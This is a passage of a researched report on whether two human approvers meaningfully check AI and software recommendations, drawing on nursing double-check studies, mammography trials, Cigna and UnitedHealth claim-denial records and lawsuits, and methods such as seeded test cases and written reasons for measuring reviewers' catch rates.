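For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in children's wards. Most nurses did the double-checks their hospital required, but rarely independently, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study (2020). Usually the check was "primed", meaning the second nurse already knew the answer they were expected to confirm. Errors were no less frequent or serious with primed checks than with single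 checks.

Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, according to the abstract in IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors*. At the older study's rates, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking, though nurses would have spent part of that time on a single check anyway. A hospital might well decide those hours are better spent elsewhere. An insurer could accept many more checks per error prevented if a typical error cost it $100,000.

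Westbrook and colleagues found fewer and less serious errors when nurses double-checked a dose without being required to. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a second opinion has a specific doubt and gets a real answer. But more careful nurses, who would have made fewer errors anyway, may be more likely to ask. Nobody assigned the checks at random, so the study can't separate these explanations.

Interviews and observations help explain why required checks become a formality. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's hospital units, describes a rule requiring two registered nurses to sign for each medicine. The researchers called the checks "performative at best". Staff were short of time, and some saw no point in rechecking a familiar drug for a familiar patient, with one nurse saying of an unchanged dose that "it was right on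 Wednesday, it's still right today".

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of whether nurses do the required double-checks. Common obstacles were interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse available. They warn that junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague. In observational studies, nurses did from about half to nearly all of the required checks, but researchers often counted a check as done if the records showed a second signature. An insurer that measures compliance by counting approvals would have the same problem. Its software won't make a payment without both approvals, so compliance would always appear to be 100%.

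### Two radiologists reading one mammogram

In many breast screening programs, two radiologists read every mammogram. A screening round finds about three to five cancers per 1,000 women, so both readers spend nearly all their time on normal images.

Double reading has had mixed results in studies. Cymek cites some that found a small increase in detected cancers, one that found none, and one in which the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. A Dutch study compared second readers who could see the first reader's conclusion with others who couldn't. Hiding it led to slightly more detected cancers and slightly more false alarms. None of these studies measured effort, for example by timing the readers, so they can't show whether loafing explains the small gains. Another possible explanation is that both readers find the same tumors hard to see.

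A Swedish trial, published in January 2026, tested whether every mammogram needs two readers. Gommers and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each woman's scans without AI. In the other, AI software scored the scans for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

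Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer, a cancer news site.

The trial is strong evidence against assuming that having two people check every case is the safest arrangement. It is much stronger evidence than the laboratory experiments because it involved real patients and radiologists doing their normal work. But it doesn't show that a second reader is useless. The AI group had fewer second readings but also had software that marked suspicious areas, and the trial can't separate the effects of these two differences. A single radiologist without AI might have done worse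 than either group.

An insurer might copy this by letting software choose which large claims need a medical reviewer, but the two cases differ. The Swedish software estimated the chance of cancer from the scan, and a radiologist looked at every scan whatever the score. Claims software would more likely estimate the chance that its own recommendation was wrong, and that estimate wouldn't account for a record the software had missed.

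The trial's researchers could also count the cancers that both procedures missed, because many of these caused symptoms before the next screening. Insurers get much less of this kind of feedback. To find out whether the software was choosing the right claims, an insurer would have to send a medical reviewer a random sample of the claims the software didn't choose as well.

### Two people with different expertise

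In nearly all these pairs, both people had the same role. Both radiologists looked for cancer, both nurses checked the same dose, and both students in the chemical plant monitored the same reaction chambers. Skitka's pilots and co-pilots had somewhat different jobs, but she told both to watch the same instruments. None of these studies tested two specialists answering different questions about one AI recommendation, as an adjuster and a medical reviewer would.

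The disability examiners and medical consultants described earlier do have distinct roles, but they were not checking AI recommendations.

Checkers may loaf less when their roles differ. Cymek cites research from 1982 in which people loafed more when their contributions duplicated someone else's. A medical reviewer who knows that the adjuster can't read a spinal scan has less excuse to leave the scan to him. She should also learn little from his approval about whether the claimant needs a second operation.

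A hospital simulation offers some evidence that different professions notice different errors. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff prepared and gave an opioid in a setting with planted hazards. Physicians were more likely to spot a documented allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were more careful about expiry dates and more often chose the correct syringe. This pattern would make a mixed pair stronger than two physicians or two nurses, but only if they carry out the check. Participants completed a median of only one of the seven steps in the double-check, and no profession did significantly better than the others.

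Using approvers from different roles could also leave some checks undone because they belong to neither specialist, such as checking whether the software has counted the same hospital bill twice. The adjuster may assume that the medical reviewer compared the bills with the treatment records, while the reviewer assumes that the adjuster did this when adding up the bills. Two adjusters would at least both regard checking the total as their job.

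A direct experiment would not be difficult to design. Researchers could give the same claim files and AI recommendations, containing known coverage and medical errors, to single adjusters, pairs of adjusters, and pairs of one adjuster and one medical reviewer. They could let partners see each other's answers in half the pairs of each type.

The number of cases needed depends on how much medicine the adjusters know. In the earlier example, two adjusters missed 35% of errors and the mixed pair missed 18%. Each kind of pair would have to judge about 100 wrong recommendations for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or somewhat more because judgments from the same pair tend to be alike. With senior adjusters who catch 40% of medical errors, two adjusters missed 17% of all errors and the mixed pair missed 16%, so each kind of pair would have to judge about 15,000 wrong recommendations.

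Counting medical and coverage errors separately would make the experiment far more practical. In that example, even with the senior adjusters, two adjusters miss 36% of the medical errors and the mixed pair misses 12%. About 50 medical errors for each kind of pair would be enough to detect that difference. The mixed pair would miss more of the coverage errors, 18% compared with 4%. An insurer could then weigh the two results by how much each kind of error harms it and its claimants.

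## What records of real insurance reviews show

People in experiments know they are being studied, and they seldom decide more than a few hundred cases. Records of insurers' everyday work don't have those limits, but few are public, and most of those came out through leaks and lawsuits. The records below all come from US health insurance. In nearly all of them, a single physician signed each denial, and in some, a nurse or simple software made the recommendation instead of AI.

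### Denials in batches at Cigna

In the fall of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for it. A medical director, one of the physicians who review claims for the company, signed a letter calling the test medically unnecessary. In 2023, the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the same medical director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

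Cigna reviews some claims through a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A doctor's bill carries one code for the test and another for the patient's diagnosis. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna covers that test. If it is, Cigna pays automatically; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director as a proposed denial. Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors signed these denials in batches without seeing any patient records, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

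The savings came largely from making review cheap. Review by a nurse and then a physician could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the claim itself, so Cigna had been paying many small claims without it. That was sensible by the threshold formula given earlier. Batch signing cut the cost of a denial to almost nothing. When Cigna added a test of the nervous system to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Cigna estimated in a company document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

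ProPublica's figures come from internal Cigna documents. One spreadsheet listed the number of cases for each medical director under the heading "PxDx", and former Cigna doctors said these were denials. It listed more than 300,000 cases over two months of 2022, about 264,000 of them under three physicians. The documents also showed an average of 1.2 seconds per case, but ProPublica didn't explain how Cigna measured this.

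### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) said that the reporting misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. In that statement and a longer one on its website, Cigna made these points:

- The software only matches codes. It doesn't use algorithms, AI or machine learning.
- The review happens after treatment, so it can't deny anyone care.
- It covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as vitamin D screening and chemical peels, that are necessary only for certain diagnoses.
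- Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it, and the denials are less than 1% of all Cigna claims.
- Doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill patients for a refused claim, so most patients pay nothing extra.
- A doctor can resubmit the claim with a corrected code, or appeal.
- The savings go to employers and other clients, and medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.
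- Medicare and other insurers use similar processes.

PxDx compares codes with a list, which makes it an algorithm in the ordinary sense. Cigna is right that it is very different from software that reads a 900-page file and proposes a settlement, but it is still relevant here because the medical director had to decide whether to accept what a computer proposed.

Most of Cigna's other points are about how much harm the denials did, not how carefully anyone checked them. For example, the 94% figure describes claims that no physician needed to see. If the same percentage applied in early 2022, the software screened about 5 million claims in those two months and sent 6% of them to medical directors.

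When patients sued, Cigna responded to the charge about checking. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that gives both sides' positions, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another. It says medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim. That list doesn't include the patient's medical records. So even by Cigna's account, the physician was checking the software's answer against much the same information the software had used. Such a check could catch a malfunction, but not a diagnosis code that the patient's doctor had entered wrongly.

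### What an average of 1.2 seconds can prove

If the average is right, physicians spent 100 hours in all on the 300,000 denials. At most 1 in 200 denials could have received a proper four-minute review, because those reviews alone would have taken all 100 hours. At most 12% could have received even ten seconds. So although the average gives no detail about any one claim, it shows that physicians read the files in at most a tiny minority of cases.

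The short average review time doesn't prove that the denials were wrong. If Cigna's list was medically sound and the codes were correct, a physician who studied the file for an hour would have reached the same answer as one who signed off with a click. A longer average wouldn't prove that reviewers were careful either, since a file can be open while no one is reading it. Testing reviewers on files with known errors would reveal much more.

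Van Terheyden's appeal shows that more time doesn't guarantee a better answer. A second Cigna physician upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

At four minutes each, reviewing 300,000 claims individually would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 physicians working full time for two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors and would be inefficient. He may well be right about $350 blood tests. But if a claim is too small to justify a physician's attention, a physician's signature on it seems to add little.

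### Four minutes for a prior authorization

Cigna reviewed more expensive care differently. Nurses looked at each request first and could approve it. They sent the cases they wanted to deny, or weren't sure about, to a medical director. Two people therefore looked at each of these cases, but only the physician had to sign.

Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, wrote about Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna for more than 15 years. They obtained the monthly dashboards that Cigna shared with more than 70 of its physicians. The dashboards from early 2022 listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a prior authorization, two to five minutes for most drug requests, and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision.

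Cigna said that handle time was the average time its medical directors took, but Day and others understood it as a maximum. The dashboards also gave each physician a score. Rucker and Armstrong were able to reproduce it for 87% of the physicians by adding up the handle times for all of a physician's cases and dividing by the hours worked. By that formula, a physician who spends six minutes on every case with a four-minute handle time scores 67%. In October 2020, Cigna told Day to raise her score to at least 70% or risk losing her job.

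Cigna disputed much of this account. It called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it doesn't let physicians rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. It said the dashboards were mainly for planning how many physicians it needed, although managers might use them to discuss a physician whose numbers were far from everyone else's. It also said the reporters' copy was inaccurate, but didn't identify an error, and said it was reassessing how it used the dashboard.

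Cigna said it did not link pay to denials or handle times. But in a 2019 email, Day's manager wrote that transaction volume, a similar measure on the dashboard, was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. A physician with fixed hours can raise that volume only by deciding faster, so I see little difference between rewarding volume and rewarding speed.

The two sides also disagreed about whether approving or denying was quicker. Cigna said approving everything would be quicker, because a denial requires a deeper review and a letter. Day and another former medical director said denying was quicker, because the nurse had already drafted the wording and the physician only had to paste it in. Whichever is generally true, a physician who receives a file with a denial already written can finish it fastest by agreeing. Claims software that drafts the denial letter along with its recommendation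 would create the same incentive to agree.

Day described several errors she caught. One nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Another recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck when the injury was to the hip. In an appeal, she found that Cigna had refused a test as unnecessary for a patient with a sexually transmitted disease, when the patient had toenail fungus. These were mistakes about the facts in the file more than about medicine, and a physician who relied on the nurse's summary would have missed them.

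The records don't show what share of errors reviewers caught, because nobody counted the errors that Day and her colleagues let through. Day said she and others had asked how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions, but nobody would tell them.

### The lawsuit over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). According to Cigna's summary of the ruling, the patients could not point to any plan terms that required coverage of their tests or prohibited a system like PxDx.

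The claim that Cigna broke its duty under federal law to run the plans in their members' interests also survived, as did a claim based on California's rule that physicians must make decisions about medical necessity. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reported that the judge also found that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients can't easily know which process produced a denial, and Van Terheyden had never heard of PxDx when his bill arrived.

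A fourth plaintiff left the case under the August 12 *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remain. Twelve days later, in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the judge for slightly later deadlines. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Under the proposed dates, arguments over whether the patients can sue on behalf of everyone affected would run until March 2027. The trial date is November 30, 2027. The court hasn't yet decided whether signing in batches was lawful.

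### nH Predict and nursing home stays

A second lawsuit concerns a more sophisticated tool and much more expensive care. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying for rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) describes the case from an industry critic's viewpoint.

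His estate and other patients allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict in place of physicians to decide when to stop paying. The program estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. According to Potter, internal documents from naviHealth, the subsidiary that runs the program, set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the estimate, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, the estimate worked largely as a limit on care.

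UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict program decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the process using statements from company staff. According to these statements, about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, physical therapists and similar professionals) can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who decide without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the program to plan for a patient's discharge and to help choose when they review whether the stay is still necessary.

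Even on this account, the program could affect denials. If it predicts 17 days, a coordinator may schedule a review for around day 17, and a patient whose case is reviewed can lose coverage that day. The software could then influence which patients faced a decision, and when, even if a physician decided each case independently. Whether and how often this happened is an empirical question.

The court has ruled on which claims can go ahead and what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over, but not on who made the decisions:

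| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Federal Medicare law overrides most of the claims. The patients can still argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. |
| September 2025 | UnitedHealth can't confine the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict replaced physicians. |
| March 2026 | UnitedHealth must hand over documents about the program's design, use and oversight, but not its source code, data or rules. |
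| September 2026 | UnitedHealth can add a new defense, and the patients have until October 14 to name their experts. |

In the March 2026 *Order* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, the magistrate judge expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The order also requires UnitedHealth to hand over performance reviews and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors, and papers from its internal AI review board. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the company must also name the staff involved in denials for 300 members. These records could show whether staff were penalized for departing from nH Predict's estimates.

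UnitedHealth had produced nearly 55,000 pages in the case by February 2026, but the most striking figure so far comes from a 2024 Senate report cited in the order. The report found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. However, naviHealth took over the reviews in the same month that nH Predict came into use, so new staff and new policies could also explain the rise.

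The latest ruling, recorded in a *Minute Entry* (2026) of September 1, followed a dispute about money. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the human review they had been promised. UnitedHealth's new defense is the filed-rate doctrine, which roughly means that customers can't recover money for a price that a regulator has approved. If this defense succeeds, it could defeat that claim for damages without anyone deciding how carefully the physicians checked.

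### A settlement over bulk denials

In July 2023, the US Labor Department sued UMR, another UnitedHealth subsidiary, in a case that didn't depend on patients finding out how UMR had processed their claims. UMR processes claims for self-insured employer plans, which the state laws on human review generally don't cover. The department alleged that UMR had wrongly denied claims in at least 2,136 of these plans since 2015.

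The complaint alleged that UMR decided emergency room claims from diagnosis codes alone, although the legal test is whether an ordinary person with those symptoms would have thought it was an emergency. Someone with chest pain that turns out to be indigestion can meet that test, but the final diagnosis code wouldn't show it. UMR also "simply denied" all claims for urine drug tests between 2015 and 2018 without considering medical necessity, according to Healthcare Dive's account of the complaint. It changed that policy only after it found that 98% of emergency room drug test claims were succeeding on appeal.

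UMR agreed to pay at least $20.25 million. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Settles With Labor Department for $20 Million* (2025) reported that patients would get $68.85 for each drug test claim, and up to $103.27 more with the right documents. A court approved the deal in March 2025, and UMR promised not to use the two procedures again. The company told the Star Tribune that the procedures were no longer in place (*UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial*).

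UMR settled, so no court ruled on the allegations, and KFF points out that they didn't necessarily involve AI. But if they were true, UMR had a very clear warning in its appeals and took about three years to act on it.

### How common AI is, and how often insurers say no

In 2024 the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, surveyed 93 large health insurers in 16 states, and 84% said they used AI or machine learning. According to KFF, the uses ranged from prior authorization to programs for managing chronic disease. The 84% figure therefore doesn't show how many insurers use AI to recommend denials, or how closely anyone checks those recommendations.

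Michelle Mello and three colleagues at Stanford University examined that second question in the journal Health Affairs. They warn that insurers' reviewers may lack the time, expertise and incentives to check AI recommendations well, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). They also note that no public data show whether AI makes insurers' decisions better or worse. Mello criticizes insurers for complaining of unfair treatment without releasing the information that would support their complaint.

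Better data exists on insurance decisions in general. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests between 2019 and 2023. In 2023 they made nearly 50 million decisions and denied 3.2 million requests, according to Potter. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials, and the plans reversed about 82% of the ones appealed.

### Why 82% is not the error rate

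People are more likely to appeal a denial when they have a strong case, so appeal results don't show that about four in five of all denials were wrong.

Very different error rates can produce the same appeal statistics. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 120 of the denials, and 98 of those appeals succeed, which matches the Medicare Advantage figures. If patients appeal half of all wrong denials, there were 196 wrong denials, and the error rate is about 20%. If they appeal wrong and right denials equally often, the error rate is about 82%.

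Without an assumption about who appeals, the error rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 98% of denials. The 98 successful appeals are about 10% of all denials, which is the error rate if every unchallenged denial was right, but the rate rises to 98% if every unchallenged denial was wrong.

The often-quoted "90% error rate" for nH Predict has the same problem, more severely. The lawsuit alleges that about 90% of appeals against the tool's denials succeeded, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The successful appeals therefore amount to fewer than 1 in 500 denials and are very weak evidence about the rest.

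A denial that is reversed on appeal may have been reasonable given what the first reviewer had. Insurers can't see patients' full medical records, and Stanford Health Policy notes that they rely on summaries that non-clinical staff at doctors' offices often prepare. If the doctor sends a missing test result with the appeal, the insurer may then approve the request. A second approver reading the original file would probably have denied it too, and asking for the test result would have helped more. Insurers also sometimes uphold a wrong denial, as Cigna did at first with van Terheyden.

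High reversal rates are still a good reason to investigate. The direct way is to have an independent reviewer check a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

WISeR, Medicare's six-state pilot with AI companies, could eventually provide a useful comparison. Traditional Medicare required fewer than 400,000 prior authorizations in 2023, and the pilot adds review for services that patients could previously get without it. KFF's May 2026 account describes the pilot's design but gives no denial or reversal rates.

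### What is missing for large claims

The worst practices in these records probably don't carry over to large claims. Dual sign-off is meant for a few expensive decisions, while most of the records concern large numbers of small claims. PxDx handled tests that cost a few hundred dollars, and UMR's drug test payments were even smaller. Nobody would sign 50 settlements of $400,000 in ten seconds, and an injured driver with a lawyer is much more likely to challenge a bad decision than a patient with a $350 bill.

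Time pressure might weaken a two-approver rule. Day's cases included life-saving drugs and complex surgery, and the dashboards listed four minutes for a prior authorization regardless of its cost. An insurer that scored its reviewers this way could require two signatures on its most expensive cases and get two hurried reviews.

The records also come from companies that someone had a reason to sue or expose. An insurer whose physicians read every file carefully is unlikely to appear in them, so the records can't show how common careless review is.

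The records reviewed here include no cases in which two people each had to approve an AI recommendation. The data from Lloyd's and the Social Security disability program involve two decision-makers, but not AI. To judge dual sign-off, an insurer would need to record the software's recommendation on each large claim, each approver's first answer, and what later turned out to be true.

The records are even less complete for mistaken payments than for mistaken denials, because nobody appeals a payment that is too high. An insurer will learn of these overpayments only if it looks for them.

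## Making approvers check, and testing whether they do

A check is meaningful if the approver has the evidence to find an error, the competence to recognize it, the time to look and the power to refuse, and if the insurer knows what share of errors the approver catches. Regulators and researchers already recognize most of these conditions. In *meaningful human involvement*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, asks whether a person can really influence a decision before it applies and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, adds that success depends on how detectable the errors are. The definition includes the catch rate because an approver could meet all the other conditions and still sign without reading.

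An insurer can test each part:

- Evidence: a colleague who sees only what the approver can open is able to find a known error.
- Competence: the approver finds the error when told that the file contains one.
- Time: the approver still finds such errors at normal working speed.
- Power: justified objections change the decision and don't count against the approver's pay or rating.
- Catch rate: the insurer has measured it recently, on errors like the ones its software makes.

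Comparing approvers' results with and without a warning helps to locate a problem. A medical reviewer who finds a missing scan only after a warning knows enough medicine to notice it, but probably needs more time or a better reason to look.

The catch rate doesn't have to be very high for a check to be worthwhile. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct assessments. They caught a larger share of errors when the AI reported something that wasn't there (51%) than when it missed something that was (40%). On a $400,000 claim, a 44% catch rate could well justify the cost of the check, as long as the insurer doesn't overestimate the rate.

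### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is much easier to measure than the catch rate, because the insurer doesn't need to know which recommendations were wrong. For the same reason, it reveals little about checking. Suppose reviewers change 20 of 1,000 recommendations, an override rate of 2%:

| Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | Correct recommendations stopped | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
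| 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| 100 | 5 | 15 | 5% |

The reviewers in the top row are perfect, and those in the bottom row do more harm than good unless a missed error is at least three times as harmful as a false stop. A manager who sees only the 2% can't tell the two groups apart. A target for overrides would be worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting files at random.

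A high override rate can also mislead, because people may be overriding correct advice. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of all trials, including 20.8% of all trials in which the advice was correct. If the experiment's four groups were about the same size, the reported figures imply that participants caught only about 39% of the AI's errors. Showing them more detail and explanations made them accept more of the correct advice but did not detectably improve how often they caught wrong advice.

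### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have a similar problem, because real bombs are so rare that nobody can judge baggage screeners by how many they find. Many airports therefore use software that inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. When a screener raises the alarm, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image.

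The insurance equivalent is a seeded case, a test case with a known error that the insurer places among real ones. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose much the same for AI advice in general, and compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. They have no trial data, and the evidence from airports is much better.

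*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners who found more fake threats were also more likely to find real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. But the screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the fakes. A seeded test may therefore show which approvers check well but overstate how many real errors they catch.

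Seeding may also improve checking, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), students searched for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. They found more of these Ts when the researchers added displays that always contained one. When there were two kinds of target, students improved mainly at finding the kind in the added displays. If an insurer plants only mistyped amounts, its reviewers may therefore get better at spotting those but no better at spotting missing scans.

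### What 40 seeded errors can show

Suppose an insurer plants 40 errors and its reviewers catch 30, a catch rate of 75%. With so few tests, luck matters a good deal. Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions, gives this range:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.75, *n* is 40, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, which gives an interval of roughly 60% to 86%. If half of the errors concern coverage and half concern medicine, each specialist has only 20 to find, and catching 15 gives an interval of 53% to 89%. Estimating the rate to within 5 percentage points either way would take about 290 tests.

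Even a rough catch rate makes it possible to estimate from the overrides how many errors approvers missed. Suppose an independent expert finds that 15 of the 20 overrides in 1,000 cases were justified. If approvers catch 75% of errors, there were 20 errors and they missed 5. Using the ends of the catch rate's interval gives a range of about 2 to 10 missed errors. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

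The same tests need to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject a case, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error. The airport system had no usable data on false alarms. An insurer can collect that data by including test cases with no errors.

### Too few large claims

The screeners averaged 345 tests every six months. A medical reviewer who reads five large files a week sees about 260 a year, so seeding one test file for every ten real ones would give her only 26 tests a year. She would need a year and a half to reach 40 tests.

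Ranking individuals takes far longer. Buser and colleagues calculated that it takes 214 tests on average before 80% of the variation in screeners' scores reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. They recommend at least that 80% standard when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. The medical reviewer would need about eight years to complete 214 tests. Claims reviewers may differ from one another more or less than screeners do, but an insurer still shouldn't discipline someone for missing two of five seeded errors.

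Pooling the results of eight reviewers with five seeded cases each gives 40 results, enough for a rough estimate of how the team performs. The confidence interval should be somewhat wider than for 40 independent results, because one person's results tend to be alike. A good average can also hide a reviewer who catches nothing. Shorter tests, such as one medical question with 40 pages of records, would give more data, though errors would be easier to find there than in 900 pages.

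Seeding is expensive for large claims. At the earlier assumed price of $300 a review, 40 tests of one approver cost $12,000, plus the cost of preparing them.

### Protecting claimants and hiding the test

Hunter and colleagues consider unannounced tests in ordinary work the most realistic, but recommend a separate test environment where the danger is too great. They urge particular caution with irreversible decisions, which would include a signed settlement. Planting an error in a live claim would also delay it, and the approver might still remember the wrong figure after learning about the test.

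Testing approvers with copies of closed claims is safer than planting errors in live ones. The insurer can change the names and dates, put an error in the AI's recommendation, and send the file through the usual queue. It must mark the case as a test in its payment and letter systems so that they take no action on it, whatever the approvers answer. The insurer should reveal the error once both approvers have replied, and leave the case out of the figures it reports to regulators.

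Reviewers may learn to spot the fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images. The screeners judged that 34% contained visible flaws or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it had placed the threat in a bag. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognize the images.

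Some details can reveal that a claims file is a test, such as a claimant who doesn't appear in any other company system or a scan in an outdated format. Insurers can ask reviewers after each test whether they suspected it, and calculate the catch rate separately for those who didn't. Insurers should use each test case only a few times, because reviewers talk to each other.

Hunter and colleagues warn that tests can make staff anxious or push them into rejecting good advice. They suggest explaining each test afterward and starting with a simple warning for people who miss errors. That seems right for insurers too, especially because a few tests provide little evidence about any one person.

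### Written reasons and a first answer

Once an insurer can measure catch rates, it can try to raise them. Among the changes considered here, requiring written reasons has the clearest experimental support. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a short proposal they had written. Four were deliberately bad, for example because they cited invented research. Some students, chosen at random, had to write a reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion. In the main comparison, of 129 students, those who gave reasons accepted 41% of the bad suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They didn't accept fewer of the good ones.

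Insurers should require approvers to give a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Tao and colleagues' students had to write something whichever way they decided, while participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment had to type only when they objected.

Many of the students' reasons were poor, however, such as "it's reasonable" for accepting a bad suggestion. The students were also judging changes to their own short proposals, which they knew far better than an approver knows a stranger's medical history. An approver could also ask a chatbot to write the reason. Asking approvers to cite the page that settled the question would at least give them a reason to open the original record.

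The evidence is more mixed for having approvers record their own answer before they see the AI's. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which this and similar measures made people accept fewer recommendations, whether right or wrong. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, some participants saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own. When the AI was wrong, it contradicted them 74% of the time, and they kept their correct answer in 84% of those cases. They were therefore right in about 62% of the cases where the AI was wrong. But they also kept 41% of their own wrong answers when the AI correctly contradicted them, and they did not perform significantly differently overall from people who saw the advice in the ordinary way.

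For a large claim, the trade-off may still be worthwhile, because a missed error usually costs more than a second look. Saving approvers' first answers also lets an insurer measure how they respond to AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses cases in which a person's first answer differs from the AI's to measure how often people switch to correct advice and how often they switch to incorrect advice. An insurer can calculate both rates once it learns who was right.

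### Evidence without a recommendation

Software could organize the evidence and leave the conclusion to the approver. For the van claim, it would show the medical reviewer the scans and surgeon's notes in order, without a figure for a second operation. Two experiments tested this idea, and neither clearly showed that it made people more accurate.

Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical providers 12 simulated emergencies involving injured children. Providers made more correct decisions with organized information plus a recommendation than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. Information alone was not significantly better than no AI, or significantly worse than information plus a recommendation. The experiment was too small to show much about which display is better.

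Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, studied both how many mistakes people make and what kind. Their 290 participants decided whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no AI, some saw recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present.

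The study used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how readily they say yes:

sensitivity: *d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

threshold: *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]
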